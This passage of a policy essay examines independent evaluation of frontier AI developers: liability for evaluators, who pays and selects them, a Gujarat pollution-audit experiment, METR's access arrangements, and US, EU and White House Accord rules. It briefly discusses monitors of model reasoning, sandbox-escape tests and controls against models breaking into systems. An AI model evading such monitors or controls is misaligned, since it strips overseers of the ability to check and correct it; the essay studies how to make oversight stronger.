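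The contract excerpts that OpenAI published are stricter than its description of them. OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts require written approval before an assessor publishes, and they don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. They also define the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An assessor bound by these terms might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing. OpenAI could fix this by letting every assessor disclose who had to approve a report and on what grounds they could refuse.

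Developers should also have to repeat the limits the reviewer stated whenever they cite a review to support a safety claim. British company law similarly requires a company that publishes figures outside its full annual accounts to state whether the auditor's report on those accounts was qualified. For Sol, one extra sentence in the system card would be enough, saying that METR does not consider this evaluation formal oversight and that OpenAI had the right to block some of its conclusions.

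### A duty to named users

The opposite remedy is to let named users, such as the developer's board or a regulator, rely on the review for a named decision, and to make the evaluator owe them a duty of care. This fits the reasoning in Caparo, because the evaluator would know who was using the report and for what purpose. Barclays also shows that the named user should sign an agreement with the evaluator and pay part of the cost.

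The main argument for a duty is the same as the one for making a lead reviewer liable. An evaluator that may have to defend its work to a board will think harder before it accepts a developer's word that two versions of a model are equally capable. The board would also know what it could rely on the report for, and could spend its own time on whatever the report left out.

Here too, a limit on damages would keep the duty affordable. Suppose Firth Lab charges $450,000, in the middle of the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lowest level of audit, and limits its liability to ten times the fee, or $4.5 million. With a 1% chance of paying the full amount, the expected cost is $45,000, or 10% of the fee. At 5% it is $225,000, half the fee, and most small evaluators would probably refuse the work. Nobody has the claims history to know which figure is closer, so an insurer would charge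 extra for the uncertainty. Damages limited in this way could not cover a catastrophe, but the prospect of losing $4.5 million would still make a nonprofit careful.

A safe harbour would instead protect any reviewer who had followed an agreed procedure, even if the conclusion turned out to be wrong. This is attractive because even a careful evaluator can easily miss a rare failure. But without settled testing standards, the protection would have to depend on a checklist, and a weak checklist would protect reviewers just for completing it. For now, a safe harbour could cover conduct that is easy to verify, such as keeping records, disclosing exclusions and telling the board about any refusal of access. A reviewer who made false statements about the work should lose the protection.

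An ordinary negligence claim would do little to enforce a duty to a regulator. Barclays could sue over an audit because it had lost money, but a regulator that relied on a bad evaluation would normally lose nothing itself, and the people harmed would be strangers to the evaluator, like the investors in Caparo. The law would need another penalty, such as a fine or a ban on further reviews. Legislators might hesitate to create one. The British government decided not to write even auditors' existing duty to third parties into statute, according to Mondaq's *Auditors and third party liability*.

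It is easier to start with the board, because no new law is needed. The evaluator can address its report to the board's safety committee and accept a duty to the company in the contract. But the company would have to sue, and its managers may be reluctant to do so if they welcomed the favourable report. The contract should therefore let the committee bring the claim without the managers' approval.

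The best argument for disclaimers is that they allow reviews that nobody would otherwise do. METR reasonably supports trying out evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Its quick review of Anthropic's August report would have been much harder to justify if METR could have been sued over it. Evaluators who could be sued would also be tempted to accept only easy questions and hedge every answer, which would be bad in a field with few qualified reviewers.

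So the duty should depend on how the developer uses the review. Evaluators should still be free to publish quick or experimental work with a clear warning about its limits. Before citing a review as a reason why a release is safe, the developer should get a reliance letter for its board, and the evaluator should be able to refuse. The board would learn from a refusal that the evaluator didn't think its own work could support the decision.

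For the Heron test, Firth Lab's letter could put the protection and the warning side by side:

"Calder's board safety committee may rely on this report when it decides whether to release Heron in February 2027, up to the limit in our contract. We accept no responsibility to anyone else. Other reviewers should not use this report as evidence about the release version until they have tested that version themselves. Calder told us the release version and the version we tested are equally capable, but we have not checked this."

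## Who pays for, selects and edits outside reviews

Firth Lab might not refuse to write that letter if Calder paid its fee and chose its evaluators afresh each year. Most proposals for independent review therefore start with the money. But payment is only one of five powers that a developer can hold over an outside reviewer:

- Payment: the developer pays the reviewer, and can pay less next time.
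- Selection: it decides who does the review.
- Scope: it decides which models, risks and dates the review covers.
- Access: it decides which systems, records and staff the reviewer can see, and for how long.
- Publication: it can delay, shorten or block what the reviewer writes.

A developer that gives up one form of control over an outside review can often get the same result through another. Suppose a foundation pays Firth Lab to test Calder's model Heron. If Calder dislikes the report, it can still invite a different lab next year. If a neutral body chooses the lab, Calder can limit the work to tests that Heron passes easily. If the neutral body also sets the scope, Calder can withhold its logs, or share them and then cut the paragraph about them from the report. In all of these cases, Firth Lab could truthfully write that it had taken no money from Calder.

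Selection is probably the hardest of the five for outsiders to notice because, while readers can see redactions in a report, a lab that Calder never invited doesn't write one.

### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on changing these powers comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a new audit system there, run with the state's pollution regulator.

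Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, and could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

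Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered the 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new system and left 240 in the old one. They changed four things:

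1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

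Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors had not been warned that their readings might be checked. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

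The table gives the results for all pollutants together. The figures are approximate, because they combine several of the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference, mostly false reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

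False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors disclosed roughly a third of violations under the old system and about six-sevenths under the new one.

Some auditing firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked in both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so even if better auditors signed up for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

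About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

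The researchers made all four changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors can keep a generous fee without doing the work. Even with backchecks, auditors who aren't assigned to plants have a reason to be known as lenient, because plants will keep hiring lenient firms. Assigned auditors also need a decent fee to cover the cost of the measurements.

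Plants still had some control over access under the new system. Only the backchecks were unannounced. Auditors in both groups booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day.

Reviews of frontier AI differ from the Gujarat audits in important ways. In Gujarat, auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, the regulator could shut a plant down, and more than 30 audit firms were available to assign. There is no comparable legal limit for misalignment, and for some subjects there may be only one or two capable evaluators.

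But the experiment is a good warning about relying on licences. Gujarat had already certified its auditors for 13 years when the experiment began, and they were still rubber-stamping. CNBC (2026) describes a proposal from Fathom, a policy nonprofit, for governments to license organisations that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big labs for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence would need to come with neutral assignment or repeated tests, and preferably both.

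### Who pays the evaluators now

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It takes no compensation for its evaluations or its reviews of companies' risk assessments, and donations provide most of its funding. It also declines gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction.

METR does accept free access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. METR calls the tokens significant. They are a kind of payment, and a yearly figure for each company would help readers judge its size. If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR could buy them with donors' money. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model, so the access gives developers much more power over METR than the tokens do.

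METR can avoid this problem when anybody can download the model. It has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, so those developers held none of the five powers. It can't do this for the models that OpenAI or Anthropic use only internally, which are the ones METR most wants to study.

Donations have grown very quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison overstates the growth a little, since donors may spread commitments over several years. Even so, $71 million would cover up to about 70 audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, which they priced at $1 million or more each. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and could not do nearly that many, so it is limited more by people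 and access than by money.

Some evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing its urgency, but wrote that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Losing one client would hurt Accenture much less than it would hurt a startup, but a large consultancy has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose AI its clients use.

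Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that not getting paid is only part of independence, because an auditor also has to ask whether an unfavourable report will lose it business. This concern also applies to METR, because a developer could decline to invite it back even though it has no fee to lose.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

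Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publishing rights and also get employee-like access.

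The table compares Anthropic's arrangements with three evaluators. Faculty's tier is not public.

| Power | METR (third tier) | SecureBio (first tier) | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR's own funds | Not stated | Anthropic pays |
| Selection | Anthropic chose it | Anthropic chose it | Anthropic chose it |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour, among other areas |
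| Access | Close to an employee's | Narrower | More limited than METR's |
| Publication | No veto, some redactions | Anthropic must approve | More limited than METR's |

METR's terms are good, and they improved late. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Public pressure may well have helped, though Anthropic may already have been moving that way.

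CNA lists the main exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture, or how it is built. The last exception worries me most, because details kept secret can also be evidence about safety.

METR's judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested partly on the model's architecture. Architecture can also determine whether a model reasons in readable text or in internal numbers that no monitor can follow. A reviewer who may not publish a change in architecture can still warn readers that something is missing, and METR has the right to do so. But even a narrow right to redact can allow a lot to be removed, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research showed.

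Anthropic still selects the reviewers. Its conflict rules for reviewers of risk reports cover financial and personal ties, but a reviewer who hopes to work for Anthropic next year could satisfy them. A better check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to approve the choice of reviewers when it requests a review, because the decision then no longer rests with the managers whose work is under review.

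Anthropic compared METR's position with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, he argued, so they will leave some things unread. He sells security services, but his reasoning about the volume is sound. The comparison is also weak because regulators choose the examiners and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

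### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The three fired researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking up and for working with outsiders. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but that a manager told him he was fired for how he had done it, giving no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had spoken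 too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It agreed with the letter on the need to keep models monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts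 with outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers, given OpenAI's track record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what the three researchers did. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep personnel matters private. Yet it publicly accused the researchers of something worse than they had described, without saying what, and they can't answer the accusation because they haven't seen it.

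According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian account based on Associated Press reporting, the letter states that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. This suggests care, but it also slightly supports OpenAI's position, because he may have decided for himself what was sensitive, and a company can reasonably want somebody else to make that decision. Neither side has said publicly whether OpenAI had given him a workable procedure.

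The fear about METR has not come true so far. METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, though it may have done much of that work before the dismissals. In November, OpenAI included METR among its four embedded assessors.

The fear among employees is harder to check and probably matters more. Whichever account of the dismissals is true, OpenAI's staff now have a reason to say less to outside reviewers, and METR's refusal of OpenAI's money doesn't change that. Clear written rules would help. A developer could list what staff may tell each evaluator, name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and let staff who face dismissal over such a conversation appeal to a board committee before the dismissal takes effect. If the three dismissed employees agree, OpenAI's board could also ask an outside lawyer to read their file and publish only whether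 the evidence supports the company's stated reason.

### Five ways to pay for a review

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main problem | Powers the developer still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | The reviewer has no fee to lose | A few funders may share the same priorities | Selection, scope, access and publication |
| Developer fees | Quick and plentiful | The reviewer wants the next contract | All five, unless the contract limits them |
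| Industry levy, with a neutral body that assigns reviewers | Removes payment and selection together | Needs agreement or a law, and enough reviewers to assign | Access and publication, unless the neutral body sets those terms |
| Government budgets | Can pay for long programmes and secret work | Political pressure and slow hiring | Access, unless the law requires it |
| Insurers | The payer loses money if the review is wrong | Little interest in losses above the policy limit | Access, and the choice of insurer |

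Having the developer pay for a review is the easiest arrangement, and it is tolerable for narrow work that others can repeat, such as an attempt to reach the internet from a sealed test environment. It works badly for broad judgements, because it is hard to show that a lenient opinion was wrong.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reviews, because they lose money if a flattering one leads them to underestimate a risk. But if a policy pays at most $200 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $200 million accident as in a $200 billion one, so it has no financial reason to fund research into the larger accident. It also has little reason to publish what it learns, because its competitors would benefit.

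Governments already pay for some of this work, directly through the testing institutes and indirectly through groups such as METR. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Public money doesn't come from the companies under review, but a minister who wants AI investment can still cut a reviewer's budget without interfering with its findings.

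A levy with neutral assignment of reviewers is the closest to what worked in Gujarat. The sums are small. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million, enough for ten reviews a year at $5 million each. US accounting regulation already includes a levy, since fees from listed companies fund the PCAOB, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

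Assigning reviewers is the harder part, because choosing them at random does little if only one organisation can judge tests for biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues also suggested longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn the client, which surely include frontier AI. Two or three years seems about right. Developers would need some right to object, because a reviewer with poor security could leak a model. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models earlier in the year, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A neutral body could let developers reject reviewers on security grounds stated in writing, and publish the number of rejections.

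The companies that signed the White House Accord could start this voluntarily with a small fund that pays only for repeat tests. Anthropic has already endorsed pooled funding, so refusing would be awkward for it. The fund would be weak because any member could leave after a bad result, but it would show whether assignment works before a legislature had to design it.

### Donors who share a worldview

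Critics of donor-funded evaluators argue that these organisations share an ideology. The objection has some basis. METR's stated mission includes helping the world to avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. Its supporters include donors who give because they share this worry. Funding can also be concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

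METR's record is fairly reassuring for anyone worried that such donors produce alarmist findings. It has agreed with Anthropic several times that the risk from current models was low or very low, even when it found the company's evidence inadequate. METR's donors are also more varied than the objection implies, and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

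The objection is stronger when it concerns which risks are tested. Donors who fear loss of control will pay for tests of sabotage and self-improvement, and may leave fraud, privacy or discrimination to others. Evaluators who read the same papers as developers' safety staff may also share their assumptions, especially since many of those staff fear loss of control too. That could make the evaluators too lenient about methods popular in the field. An industry levy would help, since the assigning body could hire a bank examiner or hospital safety inspector whom AI donors would not think to fund.

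### What independent money does for mutual reliance

A report can be misleading in the same way whether a biased reviewer found a problem and played it down, or a reviewer never looked for it because they relied on other reviewers to do so. Independent funding mainly addresses bias.

Suppose a developer has missed a flaw. An evaluator tests for it half the time and otherwise accepts the developer's result. When it tests, it finds the flaw 80% of the time. If the developer pays for the review, the evaluator leaves out 30% of its unwelcome findings. The table shows the chance that the flaw reaches the public.

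| | Evaluator tests half the time | Evaluator always tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |
| Independent funding | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 80% |

With these invented numbers, independent funding raises the chance from 28% to 40%, while testing everything raises it to 56% even with the bias. Because the chances multiply, fixing the lower one helps more. In Gujarat's old system, honesty was very poor. METR's honesty isn't in serious doubt, but it worked only from Anthropic's own document when it reviewed the company's August case on misalignment, so its reliance on the company is probably the bigger weakness.

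Funding can reduce reliance if the evaluator spends it on repeating the developer's tests or examining subjects that nobody has covered. It can also increase reliance, because a testing institute that knows METR took no money from a developer has good reason to trust METR's result and skip the test itself. An honest mistake does more damage when that trust is better deserved. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator thought the old audits were useless and hardly read them, so false reports fooled few people.

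Independent reviewers may also know little about one another's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, including which developer METR is working with, and that they use codenames. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it may also keep colleagues from pointing out that two projects depend on the same untested claim.

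A neutral body that assigned reviewers would at least know which subjects had no reviewer, because it would keep the list of assignments. It could spend part of the levy on reviewing those subjects, and send a second team without warning to repeat a fifth of the other reviewers' tests.

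## What laws and voluntary accords require

None of the laws or accords on frontier AI creates a neutral body that assigns reviewers to developers, but several require or encourage some form of outside review. They can be compared by asking whether the developer must name an accountable owner, whether anybody must publish what the reviewers did not examine, what level of assurance a review must give, how independent the reviewer must be, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

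### The Illinois audit

Illinois has the only US law that requires frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits. DLA Piper (2026) noted this in July, and the Californian laws passed since then don't change it. Most people call the law SB 315, its bill number. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

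The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the law, which requires it to publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

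The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. A developer could set its danger thresholds very high, follow its framework and still pass the audit. Anthropic's annual third-party check has the same weakness, since it covers only procedure.

The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This clause could make the audit much more demanding, because an auditor who takes it seriously has to check whether the company's evidence supported its claim that a model was safe. A less ambitious auditor could confirm only that somebody senior had approved the claim. Because the developer chooses the auditor, auditors will probably adopt the narrower reading unless the attorney general objects.

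The law is strongest on assigning responsibility. The auditor must assess whether the company has designated senior staff to implement its controls and given them real power to do so, but the company doesn't have to publish their names. It must also give the state three contacts, whose only role is to receive inquiries, and the state omits their details from its public list.

The rules on disclosing exclusions are much weaker. The audit report must describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't have to list what the auditor left out. Readers could work out some of the exclusions, but only if they already knew what else there was to examine.

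The law doesn't name a level of assurance. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing private companies' accounts, which call for reasonable assurance and a modified opinion when evidence is missing. If auditors follow the spirit of those rules, a developer that withheld its logs could get a qualified report. But the rules were not written for AI safety frameworks, and "best practices" is loose enough to allow much less work.

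Illinois prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still selects and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. Unlike Gujarat, Illinois doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client.

Auditors must receive all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can make them read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't keep any evidence will find it hard to show later that an opinion was justified. In financial auditing, regulators inspect the evidence that auditors keep on file.

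Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe the type of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as confidentiality allows. The state can ask for the report, but the company may redact that copy on the same grounds. The company must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a court could presumably obtain it.

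Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency agency can also charge a developer $1,000 a day if it fails to file the statement that names its contacts or to correct false information in it. The developer pays all of these penalties. The law doesn't penalise careless auditors or give the public a new right to sue. A developer could save money by skipping its first audit, since Brundage and colleagues put the price of an audit at their second level at $1 million or more. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because being the only company to refuse an audit would be embarrassing.

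According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Some delay was reasonable because there are few qualified auditors.

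### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, require much of what Illinois does. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the shared duties as a published framework, transparency reports, reports of serious incidents and registration. But neither law requires an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

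Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency reports must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply without involving any, but it must publish that fact, which is a very basic way of stating what a review excluded. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois have the same limits as each other on fines.

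In September 2026 California passed two laws about the reviewers. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which are reviewers with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to write the criteria by January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants have technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. The organisations can charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. They must report their methods and any relevant funding changes every year.

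Companies don't have to use these organisations, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary. The main incentive is that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. This is better than a safe harbour based on a checklist, because the other side can still challenge the audit's scope. However, a jury may hear that a company passed an audit and pay little attention to what the audit covered.

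AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which auditors must register before they sell or carry out a "covered" audit. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because a state board already supervises them.

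An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from working for a company for 12 months after they audited it. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after signing the report. A broader ban on relationships that would impair independence may catch the worst cases, but a lenient auditor who privately hopes for a job would be hard to catch.

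The two laws may also miss the reviews that matter most for frontier AI. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, METR could publish a test of a model's abilities without registering. This would spare researchers paperwork, but developers would keep citing unregistered reviews as evidence that a model is safe.

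### When the EU expects outside evaluation

The EU AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act itself leaves developers free to do this alone. The Code of Practice goes further and expects independent outside evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions:

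- The new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through an assessment.
- The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, because few qualified evaluators exist and repeating every test on every minor model would waste their time. But the developer decides whether the exceptions apply. An outsider would want to test the claim that a new model is no riskier than the last one, and OpenAI's inference about the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how heavily a developer can rely on a few general benchmarks. The 20-day search also suits a developer in a hurry, since a good evaluator may have no free staff that month. A developer that planned six months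 ahead would find one more easily.

The Code handles exclusions better than the American laws do. A developer's safety report to the EU's AI Office must include any outside evaluators' reports or explain why there are none. The public may get only a summary, so this disclosure is mostly to the regulator. The Code assigns internal roles for managing and checking risk but doesn't require companies to publish who holds them, and it doesn't set a level of assurance.

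The EU's penalties are far larger than those in the US. The Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for one violation. Evaluators face no comparable penalty. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. No other public body under these texts can choose a frontier developer's reviewer. This power is for investigations, so the Commission will probably never choose a reviewer for most models.

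### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they behave during training and deployment, in areas like hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't break into other systems.
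2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about break-ins follows a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, as Infosecurity Magazine points out.

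The Accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, according to an article in the National Law Review. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

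The Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test the controls or whether anybody must publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will write the rules for their own reviewers unless a government intervenes.

A deeper problem is that the company decides what "operating as intended" means. If Calder designs a monitor that reads one conversation in a thousand, and the monitor does so reliably, an auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended without anyone having to ask whether one in a thousand is enough.

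Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the most detailed criticism. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality, and that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that state their limits. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do the work would help her business, and the article discloses this. Her point about narrow scope is still right, and it fits the experiments in which many readers misjudged how much work had gone into a report. She also concedes that assurance professionals don't automatically know how to assess an AI system.

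In November, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, encouraged boards to oversee AI more actively. They write for EY, one of the largest accounting firms, which sells assurance. The advice may still be right, but accounting firms have a commercial reason to favour the kinds of assurance they already sell, such as checking that a procedure exists.

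Supporters of the Accord have a reasonable case. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called it "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so persuading it to accept any outside assessment is an achievement. The National Law Review article argues that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may age better than detailed technical rules. The Accord also leaves open the option of putting its four layers into law.

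The political change may matter most. Eastland reports that officials in the Trump administration had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good and with the risk of human extinction. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", yet he was at the lunch where the companies agreed to them. The missing definition of "independent" probably made the agreement easier to reach, since nobody had to agree on whether METR counts, but that argument is still to come.

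### The five answers compared

| Text | Named owner? | Published exclusions? | Level of assurance | Independence of the reviewer | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No, but companies report how far outsiders were involved | None, since neither requires an audit | No rules | The developer: up to $1 million in California, and up to $1 million then $3 million in New York |
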